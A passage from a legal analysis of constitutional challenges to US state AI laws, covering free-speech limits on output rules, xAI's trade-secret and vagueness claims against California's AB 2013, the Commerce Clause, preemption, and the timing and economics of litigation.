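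The Eighth Circuit affirmed in early 2026. It accepted that Franson could sue but agreed that her 16-month delay justified refusing an injunction, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional. X Corp., Musk's social media company, filed its own challenge to the law in April 2025.

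The California and Minnesota laws punish people who spread fakes. A rule that barred models from making them would be broader, because a model cannot detect whether a user wants a realistic picture of a senator for a hoax, a film or a history lesson. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the nudification ban would be much easier to defend than California's election law because California's law had restricted protected political speech. A safer election rule would cover only false statements about how, when or where to vote, since those are easy to check and contribute nothing to debate about the candidates.

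### Paxton, Chiles and chatbots that talk to children

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how far a state can go to protect young users, and they point in different directions.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see most of that material. In a 2004 case about a similar federal law, the Supreme Court had applied strict scrutiny and kept the law blocked. In *Paxton*, it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, so it may also require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the law restricted speech because of its content and should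 have faced strict scrutiny.

*Paxton* helps a state that wants age checks for sexual chatbots. It helps much less with age checks for conversations about violence, eating disorders or suicide, because Thomas relied on the traditional rule that sexual material can be obscene for children even if it is not obscene for adults. *Brown* held in 2011 that no such rule exists for violence.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), a licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The law let counselors support a young person's gender identity or sexual orientation but not help the person try to change it. The Tenth Circuit had treated talk therapy as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1. It held that the law, as applied to a counselor who only talks with clients, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and it sent the case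 back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. Justice Kagan, concurring, thought a rule that did not favor one side would raise a harder question.

*Chiles* weakens one argument states might use to restrict AI therapists. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The state might defend that law as ordinary licensing of medical treatment, but after *Chiles* it cannot assume that advice counts as conduct merely because a professional usually gives it. Illinois still has a good argument, because its law does not favor one opinion about therapy over another. A rule that let chatbots encourage a teenager's gender transition but not question it, or the reverse, would very probably fail.

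California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, shows how a state can regulate companion chatbots with fewer constitutional problems. These chatbots are designed to act as a friend or partner. An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was a person, and must remind known minors every three hours. It must keep a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis line. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from sending sexual images to minors or urging them to have sex. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

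The notice that a chatbot is not human is plainly factual and uncontroversial, so it should survive Zauderer review. The limits on sexual material are also fairly safe, because they protect only known minors and require only reasonable measures. The suicide protocol is the most exposed part because it applies to a topic, and a company that fears lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even with a user who is grieving or wants help. California can reply that the law lets operators design the protocol and that preventing suicide is a compelling interest. The Ninth Circuit could still find the protocol similar to the children's privacy law it blocked in 2024 for making companies act as censors. A clause that forbade only encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it would be much easier to defend.

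### Instructions for weapons

A rule against helping users build weapons has the most serious purpose of any output rule, and it has an unusual precedent in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer following a mail-order manual called *Hit Man* murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the case, because detailed instructions given in order to help a killer are part of the crime. Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book.

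An AI developer will not concede, as the publisher in *Paladin* did, that it intended to help criminals. A federal law on explosives and weapons of mass destruction follows the same principle as *Paladin*. It punishes teaching someone to make these weapons only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student intends one. A state could, with little constitutional risk, require a model to stop helping a user who has announced a plan to poison a reservoir. A rule that banned all instructions that might help a poisoner would also cover chemistry textbooks and much published research.

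Such a broad rule would probably face strict scrutiny. The state would easily prove a compelling interest, but a developer would object that the rule stops a model from repeating information found in any library. A legislature could respond by copying the frontier laws' exclusion for publicly available information and banning only help that substantially increases a user's ability to cause mass deaths. It would need test results showing that models provide such help. The defense from *Corley*, that a law targets what software does, would be more convincing for an agent that orders chemicals and runs laboratory equipment than for a written answer.

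### How exposed each kind of output rule is

These estimates assume that courts will treat most model output as speech.

| Rule against | Likely test | State's best interest | Weak point | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | None for obscenity and most abuse images of real children; otherwise probably strict scrutiny | Protecting identifiable people from sexual humiliation | No exception for consent, or liability without fault | Moderate as Minnesota wrote it, lower with repairs |
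| Political deepfakes | Strict scrutiny | Honest elections | Parody and criticism of candidates | Very high |
| Biased results | Rational-basis review for decisions such as hiring; strict scrutiny for a chatbot's opinions | Equal treatment | Exemptions that favour one side, or a definition that covers conversation | Low for decisions, very high for opinions |
| Harmful advice to minors | Intermediate scrutiny for age checks on sexual material; strict scrutiny for most other topics | Preventing suicide and sexual exploitation | A broad idea of "harmful", or limits that also affect adults | Moderate for narrow rules, high for broad ones |
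| Weapons instructions | None for knowing help with a crime; otherwise probably strict scrutiny | Preventing mass deaths | The same information is already public | Low for knowing help, uncertain beyond that |

A government has more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A state that imposed those standards on every chatbot would face much the same First Amendment claim that xAI brought against Colorado. The federal terms are easier to defend because a developer can decline the contract, as drug makers can leave Medicare. That defense would weaken if an agency also demanded changes to the answers the developer gives other customers, because the Supreme Court does not let the government use a contract to control what a company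 says outside it.

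## Claims that do not concern speech: trade secrets, vagueness and interstate commerce

xAI made three claims against California's training-data law, AB 2013, and only one concerned speech. The other two were that the law takes the company's trade secrets without payment and that it is too vague to obey. xAI's suit against Colorado added a claim about interstate commerce. These doctrines also apply to rules on conduct, so a company can use them against a testing rule that is nearly safe from a First Amendment challenge.

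| Claim | Rules most at risk | What a winning company gets | Drafting that weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking of trade secrets | Disclosure rules that demand technical detail in public | Usually money; an injunction if it has no adequate way to get paid | Redaction, confidential filing, advance notice |
| Vagueness | Rules that punish breach of an unclear duty, above all a duty that affects speech | An injunction against the unclear clause, or a cancelled penalty | Definitions, closed lists, official guidance |
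| Interstate commerce | Rules that favour local companies or control how a model is built or sold elsewhere | An injunction, perhaps only against the rule's use outside the state | Limiting the rule to users in the state, accepting documents written for other states |
| Federal preemption | State rules that a federal law displaces | An injunction against whatever the federal law covers | Staying out of areas that federal law already covers |

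### Monsanto's three periods

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth extends that rule to the states. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Harry Blackmun explained when forced disclosure of a trade secret counts as a taking.

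Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety research before they could sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its research. The EPA could consult that research when a rival applied to sell a similar chemical, and could release much of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. An owner can sell them or put them in a trust, and their value lies in keeping others from using them, which the owner can't do once they are disclosed.

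Not every disclosure is a taking, however. Courts usually weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. In Monsanto's case the expectations decided the matter, and they depended on what the law said when the company handed over each batch of data:

- **Before October 22, 1972**, the pesticide statute did not say whether the EPA could disclose safety data. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy, and pesticides had worried the public for so long that it should have foreseen disclosure. The company had no claim.
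- **From then until September 30, 1978**, a company could mark data as a trade secret, and the statute promised not to publish it or use it for a rival. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto got adequate compensation.
- **From October 1, 1978**, an amended statute told companies in advance what the EPA could disclose. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell, had no claim.

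The trial judge blocked the disclosure provisions, but the Supreme Court reversed him. Monsanto could not get an injunction even for the middle period, because it could sue the federal government for money.

### How Massachusetts lost its ingredient law

Companies prefer to cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law made tobacco companies give the state health department a list of the additives in each brand, in order of weight. The department could publish a list if it found that doing so could reduce risks to public health. The tobacco companies said rivals would use the lists to copy their blends, and the full First Circuit ruled for them.

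Massachusetts argued, following *Monsanto*, that the companies accepted disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes in the state. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion rejected that argument because the state offered only permission to keep selling a lawful product in return. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes his worry that the lists would make the blends "much easier to reverse engineer", and his view that a state that destroys valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

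The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where raisin growers had to give part of their crop to the government. The Court read *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell hazardous chemicals, and held that selling raisins is not a special benefit of that kind. California therefore needs courts to see AI as more like a hazardous pesticide than an ordinary product such as raisins. It has a good argument for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon, but a weaker one for AB 2013, which covers even the smallest image generator, whether or not it is dangerous.

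But AB 2013 demands far less than Massachusetts did. Massachusetts required a list of additives by weight, which is close to a recipe. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a developer with a clever new method for filtering data. The developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

### What xAI could reasonably expect

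According to xAI, it began building models in spring 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. The governor signed the bill that September. xAI had released Grok-1 and Grok-2 by then, and it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. For the two later models, xAI is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, at least for data it gathered after the law passed. It has a better claim for the two earlier models, because AB 2013 covers releases since January 2022. California can argue that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but Hattingh points out that a company cannot withdraw from a market retroactively.

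California never gave xAI an express promise like the one Congress gave pesticide makers in 1972, but xAI says that ordinary trade-secret law amounts to one. Justice Blackmun rejected a similar argument about a statute that punishes federal employees for leaking secrets, though Monsanto had already given its data to the government and xAI has not. Hattingh adds that AI regulation was so new in 2023 that no developer could reasonably assume disclosure rules would not follow. That argument goes a little far, since it would leave any new industry's secrets unprotected until legislatures had decided what to regulate.

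xAI's bolder theory is that publication is a taking in itself, as if the state had built a road across its land, so a court need not weigh its expectations at all. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case that way.

The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on Oregon's drug-price reports makes xAI's takings claim harder to win. The court also rejected the drug makers' claim that the law was a taking on its face, even though Oregon may publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it. In its motion, xAI answers that Oregon decides case by case whether to publish, while AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark anything as confidential. This omission is AB 2013's main weakness on the claim, and a one-sentence amendment could fix it.

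### Why the claim failed in March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal did not have to weigh these arguments fully, because xAI had not told him what its secrets were. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that the company's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented a ruling in its favour at that stage.

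The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe a trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what the industry already knows. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI left out the necessary detail. It did not allege that it used any unique dataset, that its datasets were meaningfully larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It even wrote in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use".

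xAI had better evidence that it guards its data. Its motion describes confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated break-ins. These measures show that xAI has something it wants to hide, but not that a high-level summary would reveal it. For its main example of a valuable source, xAI imagined a legal AI developer that trained on Justia, a free legal website, as well as on the courts' own sites.

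A better-prepared plaintiff would do the following:

1. Describe each secret in a sealed filing that only the judge and the state's lawyers can read.
2. Match each secret to the AB 2013 topic that would force it out.
3. Explain why a range or a general description would still help a rival.
4. Show when it invested in the secret, preferably before anyone had proposed the law.
5. Estimate the loss and explain why money paid later would not make up for it.

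Suppose a developer has licensed a small publisher's engine-repair manuals since 2023, and its model diagnoses engine faults better than any rival's. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose the "sources or owners" of its datasets. The developer could plausibly say that if it names the publisher, competitors will try to license the same manuals. The state would reply that the developer may write "licensed technical manuals" instead. If the attorney general accepts that wording, the developer loses nothing and has no claim.

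Sokhansanj makes the same point about the summaries OpenAI and Anthropic already posted. If California accepts these summaries as sufficient, xAI would have to show that an equally general summary would hurt it in a way that it does not hurt OpenAI and Anthropic. Popular AI reports that California told the appeals court xAI has still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

### Money or an injunction

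Even a well-pleaded takings claim may not stop a law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court let owners bring takings claims directly to federal court, but said courts generally should not block government action if the owner can get compensation afterwards. California's courts hear takings claims. A state could therefore lose the trade-secret argument and still keep its law if it was willing to pay compensation.

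xAI wants an injunction because AB 2013 itself provides no compensation. It cites a 2023 Eighth Circuit decision on a Minnesota law that made manufacturers supply free insulin. The court let the drug makers seek an injunction because otherwise they would have had to sue for payment again and again. A developer that publishes a secret loses it once and could recover its value in one lawsuit, so the comparison is imperfect. Its better argument is that nobody can put a reliable price on a secret about training data while the market changes every few months.

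The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and keeps trade secrets out of the state's own public reports. A developer that redacts something must say in general terms what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve", though he notes that they may make the documents less informative. The developer decides first what to redact, and an outsider who suspects that it removed something merely embarrassing will find that hard to prove. Confidential filing reduces this loss of information, because at least the agency can read everything.

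### Vagueness and the "high-level summary"

Due process requires a law to tell people what they must do before the state punishes them for not doing it. A law is too vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids or requires, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter when an unclear law affects speech. They are more tolerant of business regulation with civil penalties. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company can study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean. AB 2013 is a business regulation that affects speech, so a challenger can argue for the stricter standard and the state for the more tolerant one.

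xAI complained that it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant "100 words or 100 pages". The statute does not define "dataset", which might mean every website a developer copied or the public internet as a whole. It refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which might include material the developer tried and rejected. And because the list of twelve topics is "not limited to" those twelve, xAI said it could cover all of them and still break the law.

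Bernal was not persuaded. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as saying that even if the phrase is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", a precise list of required information follows it. He noted that xAI used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that give no list of factors, so he thought an open-ended list was probably clear enough. He left the question of how training differs from development for later, when he would have evidence about how the industry uses those words.

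The first of these answers is the strongest. The point about "dataset" is incomplete, since a company can use the word comfortably and still not know whether a billion web pages are one dataset or a thousand. The comparison with lists of factors is also inexact, because those lists guide an official who is making a decision, while AB 2013's list tells a company what to publish, and the company may be penalized for leaving something out.

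Bernal also declined to consider whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, because xAI had not said it licensed any and was challenging the law only as applied to itself. In fact, the company's motion also called the law vague on its face. Considering that claim probably would not have changed the result, because most developers can understand most of the twelve topics.

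xAI would have a much stronger claim if California fined it for omitting a thirteenth topic that no official had ever mentioned. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. California's attorney general could prevent such a case by publishing a model summary and promising not to penalise anyone who follows it.

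### Unclear terms in the frontier laws

The thresholds in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are mostly numbers, which are not vague even if a developer has trouble measuring whether it has reached them. Words such as "material" and "reasonable" are less precise, but courts have applied them for generations in securities and accident law.

Two other terms are more open to a vagueness challenge. One is "meaningful" human oversight, which is part of the test for whether a model's crime or cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk. If an employee approved an agent's plan but never read its 4,000 commands, people could reasonably disagree about whether the oversight was meaningful. The other is materially greater risk, which a model's deception of its developer must create to be reportable. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that increase. A state could reduce both problems by publishing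 examples and penalising only unreasonable mistakes.

A developer could hardly call its own safety framework vague, since it chose the wording, including any promise to test "thoroughly" that the state accuses it of breaking. This gives companies a reason to limit their promises carefully or make very few.

### What National Pork Producers left of the Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

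The dormant Commerce Clause mainly prohibits state protectionism. If Illinois excused Chicago companies from its AI audits, a court would almost certainly strike down the exemption. But a neutral law is not discriminatory just because it mostly affects out-of-state companies. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court let Maryland ban oil refiners from running petrol stations, although every refiner was based elsewhere. Illinois can likewise regulate large AI developers even if most of them are in California.

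AI companies more often object that one state's rule governs the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state sets the standard for all. Pork producers made nearly the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and packers sell cuts from each pig in many places. The producers said they would have to rebuild farms across the country to comply with California's law.

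All nine justices rejected the producers' first argument, refusing to strike down a state law merely because it affects how people do business elsewhere. The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The Court rejected this argument too, by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on why. Some justices thought judges cannot weigh money against the welfare of pigs, and others thought the producers had not described a large enough burden. Most of the justices still accepted the *Pike* test, so a company with strong evidence can use it.

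The national-model argument is weak against disclosure rules. A developer that publishes a web page for Californians incurs no extra cost in Texas. The three frontier laws share so much wording that one safety framework can largely serve all of them, and a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting ordinary incidents also meets California's longer one. The argument is not much stronger against rules on hosted chatbots, because the company can change what the service does in one state, as xAI admitted in the Minnesota case.

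A rule on how to train a model is harder to confine to one state. Training is too expensive for a developer to make a separate model for California, and once it posts weights online, they are available everywhere. The most useful precedent for a developer is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver could not legally cross both states without stopping to change them. A developer could make the same argument if California required a safeguard in a model's weights that Texas prohibited. Until two states' rules conflict, a developer can usually comply with the stricter state's rule, as pork producers have to.

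*Ross* also did not give states power over sales that happen entirely in other states. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties for artists when their work was resold outside the state. California's proposed power to order emergency shutdowns would therefore be safest if orders covered only service to people in California. An order to stop serving New Yorkers would be much more exposed, unless the state could show that the model's use in New York was causing harm in California.

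No court has yet decided a Commerce Clause challenge to an AI safety law. Colorado replaced its statute before a judge considered xAI's claim, and xAI made no such claim against AB 2013.

### Federal preemption

Congress could settle the matter by approving state AI rules or by displacing them. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can say so in the law, or courts can infer it when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or when federal regulation leaves the states no room. Federal law has already displaced California's rule on platforms and election deepfakes. But Congress does not appear to have passed a general law displacing state AI safety rules by early December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, and New York was still setting up its enforcement unit in November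 2026. A president cannot displace state law just by opposing it, so the federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws still needs a legal claim that a court will accept. If Congress does displace state rules, redaction and careful definitions will not save a rule that the federal law covers, and the state could argue only about how far that law extends.

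## Forecast who will sue, when, and what delay is worth

A court cannot block a rule until somebody asks it to. A badly drafted rule may stay in force for years because nobody wants to challenge it. A company with a lot to gain from delay may also sue over a sound rule and keep it on hold for years. Judging a rule's exposure therefore requires considering who might sue and what they would gain from suing, even if they lose.

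### Companies, trade groups and users

A developer that sues alone controls the arguments and can show a judge exactly what a rule does to its business. It also pays all the legal fees and takes the bad publicity, as xAI did when it challenged Minnesota's ban on fake nudes. Its motive may go beyond the rule itself. Transformer quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that supports California in the training-data case, who suspects that xAI doesn't want "government disclosure requirements for AI, period". Rashkovich opposes xAI in the case, but his theory would explain why the company is fighting so hard over a summary it has already posted.

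Suing through a trade group spreads the cost among its members and keeps their names off the complaint. NetChoice had nine full-time staff and $34 million in revenue in 2022, according to Pluribus News' *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online*, and it opened a litigation center the next year. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which build AI models, so it could challenge an AI safety rule on their behalf. A Utah legislator, Jordan Teuscher, complained that the companies play "good cop, bad cop", negotiating politely with lawmakers while NetChoice sues. NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, says members have no vote on its positions.

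The Computer & Communications Industry Association shares several members with NetChoice but also represents Apple. Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* describes the association's suit against a Texas law requiring app stores to check ages. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had personally asked the governor to abandon that law.

Users and researchers can sue too, and judges may find them more sympathetic than developers. A satirist brought the case that ended California's election-deepfake law, and academics brought the encryption cases of the 1990s. If a state required a license to post model weights, a university researcher who wanted to publish a model for others to study would probably have the best claim. Developers might let the researcher sue first.

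### The AI Litigation Task Force

The federal government can also sue. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo, created a unit whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with President Trump's policy of minimal regulation. It gave three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The memo does not mention free speech, though the last ground is broad enough to include it.

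The two specific grounds are weak against most AI safety laws, because the pork producers' case narrowed the first and there is little federal AI regulation to support the second. In the Colorado case, the department relied on equal protection instead. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in the Minnesota case, the department objected that the state's ban, unlike federal law, would cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. In the same statement, the department warned states against hindering national security.

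Both filings followed a suit by xAI. The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal singled out Colorado's original law, which the state had already repealed.

The unit may now have less time for state laws. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an October 13 memo folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also lead the prosecution of AI crimes such as fraud. The department did not say how many people would work there. For now, federal support looks more like extra help for a company that has decided to sue than a separate source of lawsuits, but the attorney general could change that with one decision.

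### What the win rates show

NetChoice has the longest recent record of suits against state technology laws. Pluribus News counted ten that it had filed between 2021 and September 2024, and trial courts had granted preliminary injunctions in nine. NetChoice (2025) reported ten new cases that year and four permanent injunctions, against laws in Arkansas, Ohio, Louisiana and Maryland. By November 2026, the case menu on its website listed 27 cases (shown beside Foster's announcement of the New York suit). It has continued to win in trial courts, including against Virginia in February 2026 (Syracuse Law Review's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*) and Arkansas in April (Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*).

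It has done much worse on appeal in 2026:

- In March the Ninth Circuit reversed much of an injunction against California's children's design code. This is the law whose risk reports the same court had blocked in 2024. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* calls the ruling NetChoice's fourth "appellate rebuke".
- In June the Sixth Circuit reversed the Ohio judgment because NetChoice had not shown that the law "is facially unconstitutional", as quoted in Mealey's' *6th Circuit Reverses Judgment For Internet Group* (2026).
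- In October the Eleventh Circuit reversed an injunction against Georgia's law on children's accounts. It also let Florida enforce its restrictions, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

NetChoice also had successes on appeal. Its *Litigation Center* reports that the Fifth Circuit kept the main part of a Texas law blocked and that the Sixth Circuit set aside a ruling against NetChoice in Tennessee. But the nine-out-of-ten figure covers only the first round. The Ohio win, one of four "decisive victories" in NetChoice's 2025 tally, lasted 14 months.

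The Ohio case also shows why an early win is valuable even if it does not last. NetChoice sued in January 2024. It later lost on appeal, but the Sixth Circuit kept the law blocked while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to take the case (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026)). Ohio still could not enforce its law in August 2026, two months after winning the appeal.

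Harvard law professor John Coates's *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (2015) covers a longer period, comparing Supreme Court cases before and after the 1976 decision that protected advertising. According to the New York Times, businesses won 20 percent of their First Amendment cases before the decision and 55 percent after, while individuals' win rate rose from 41 to 55 percent. The average number of business cases rose from 1.5 to 2.2 a year. Harvard Law School's *Will Corporate Speech Undermine Productivity* describes the business win rates as those of companies outside fields such as publishing and film. Coates thinks such suits are typically wasteful, because companies spend money to gain a legal advantage without producing anything.

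Neither count gives the odds for a particular AI rule. Plaintiffs tend to challenge laws that look weak, so companies would win a smaller share if they sued over every safety rule. The Supreme Court also chooses its cases, so the ones Coates counted are not typical of disputes that end in lower courts. Most of NetChoice's recent suits concern children's access to social media, which has little in common with a duty to report a stolen model. And a partial injunction may count as a win even if most of the law stays in force.

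The closest precedent is a better guide to the final outcome than any of these percentages. NetChoice's record is more useful for estimating delay, because it shows that trial judges often block laws that appeals courts later allow.

### The harder path for facial challenges

Many of the reversals followed from *Moody v. NetChoice*. Under that decision, a company bringing a facial First Amendment challenge must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. To show this, the company needs evidence about all the services the law covers and how the law affects them.

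In the Georgia case, NetChoice named some of its members that the law covered, including Reddit, Snapchat and YouTube, but did not give the court a full list. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that his court had "learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way", because the Supreme Court had faulted it in *Moody* for looking only at a law's most obvious applications. The opinion, quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), held that the judges lacked the evidence to do the required weighing. It did not hold that Georgia's law is constitutional.

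Iorio (2024), in *Far From a Punt*, predicted trouble for suits that seek the broadest possible relief "based on nothing more than vibes". Her organisation, EPIC, says that companies now have to sue for themselves with specific facts and are losing, citing a ruling against Google, TikTok and Meta. But EPIC files briefs against these companies, and the Texas ruling shows that trade groups can still win.

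*Moody* may protect some AI laws more than others. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a facial challenger would have to discuss everyone from xAI to a student with an image generator. The heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on only a handful of companies, so a trade group could describe the effect on each one, which would make a facial challenge much more manageable.

### Where and when to sue, and whom an injunction protects

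A plaintiff can generally sue a federal agency wherever one of the plaintiffs is based, which gave the cigarette companies a choice of courts. A company normally has to sue a state official in that official's own state, but the three frontier laws share so much wording that a developer can still choose its appeals court by choosing which law to attack first. California's law would go to the Ninth Circuit, New York's to the Second and Illinois's to the Seventh. The Ninth Circuit has the best precedent for attacking published risk summaries, since it blocked climate-risk reports in November 2026.

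Timing, however, favors a suit in New York over one in California. A developer that has complied with California's SB 53 for almost a year would struggle to persuade a judge that it urgently needs a preliminary injunction. It could still seek a final judgment, but it would have to keep complying while it waited. New York's main duties start on January 1, 2027, so a developer could still sue there before they cause any harm.

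A company that sues just before a law takes effect risks being denied temporary relief, as xAI was in Minnesota. The governor signed the nudification ban in May, and xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the ban took effect. The judge refused two days later, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", as quoted in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI later lost its bid for a preliminary injunction because of the same delay, so it had no protection until an appeals court stepped in two months after the law took effect.

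The Second Circuit takes a similar view of delay. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), a trademark case, it held that a bank's ten-week wait had undercut its claim of irreparable harm. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act more than eight months ago, so a developer that sued this month would need a good explanation for the delay.

A company can also sue too early. A judge may find the threat too remote if the agency has not yet said what the law requires, or if the duty is years away, like Illinois's audit. It is usually safest to sue soon after the governor signs the law and to file a motion that leaves the judge several months to decide. A legislature can reduce the protection the public loses to delay by leaving a long gap between signing and the start date, so that courts can settle the first round of litigation before the law takes effect.

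A successful lawsuit now protects fewer companies. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. A court may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should not go further just to protect others.

If xAI alone wins a preliminary injunction against AB 2013, California may therefore keep enforcing the law against OpenAI. A developer that sues could gain an advantage over rivals that still have to comply, which would give those rivals a stronger reason to sue or to join a trade group whose injunction covers its members. Rivals that don't sue can still benefit from a published appeals court decision, because it binds every federal trial judge in that circuit. *CASA* also left class actions available. It did not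 decide whether a court may throw out a federal agency's rule for everyone, as the judge in Georgia did with the graphic cigarette warnings.

### When a losing suit pays

Suppose a state passes a safety rule that a developer expects courts to uphold in the end. Every figure in this example is invented:

- Compliance costs $6 million a year.
- The developer has a 20 percent chance of a preliminary injunction.
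- An injunction would last two and a half years, until the state wins on appeal.
- The whole case costs $2 million in legal fees.

If the developer gets the injunction, it avoids $15 million in compliance costs. A 20 percent chance of that is worth $3 million. After fees, the suit has an expected value of $1 million, although the developer will probably be refused an injunction and is certain to lose the case. The formula is:

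chance of an injunction × years of delay × yearly compliance cost − legal fees

The developer breaks even if its chance of an injunction is about 13 percent. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | +$1 million |
| Compliance costs $500,000 a year, as for a short web page | −$1.75 million |
| Compliance costs $60 million a year, as for a redesigned product | +$28 million |
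| The chance of an injunction is 5 percent | −$1.25 million |
| The delay lasts one year | −$0.8 million |
| Legal fees are $4 million | −$1 million |

The formula multiplies the chance of an injunction, the delay and the compliance cost, so a 10 percent change in any of them has the same effect. The compliance cost matters most because it varies most from rule to rule. A short disclosure might cost a hundredth as much as a change to the product, while the chance of an injunction rarely varies that widely. If compliance costs $60 million a year, the suit is worth its cost even with a chance of just over 1 percent.

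The example assumes compliance costs the same every year. If most of the cost is a reporting system the developer must build once, an injunction only postpones the expense. Putting off a $5 million project for two and a half years saves about $0.9 million at 8 percent interest, even if the injunction is certain.

Trade group members share legal fees, so a suit can be worth filing at lower odds. If ten companies each face the costs in the example and split the $2 million, each breaks even at just over a 1 percent chance of success. That helps explain why NetChoice files so many suits.

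Federal law also favours the company on fees. A plaintiff that wins a final judgment on a constitutional claim can usually recover its legal fees from the state, while a state that wins rarely recovers its own unless the suit was frivolous. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction does not entitle a plaintiff to fees if the case then becomes moot. A state that expects to lose can therefore avoid paying the company's fees by repealing its law before final judgment.

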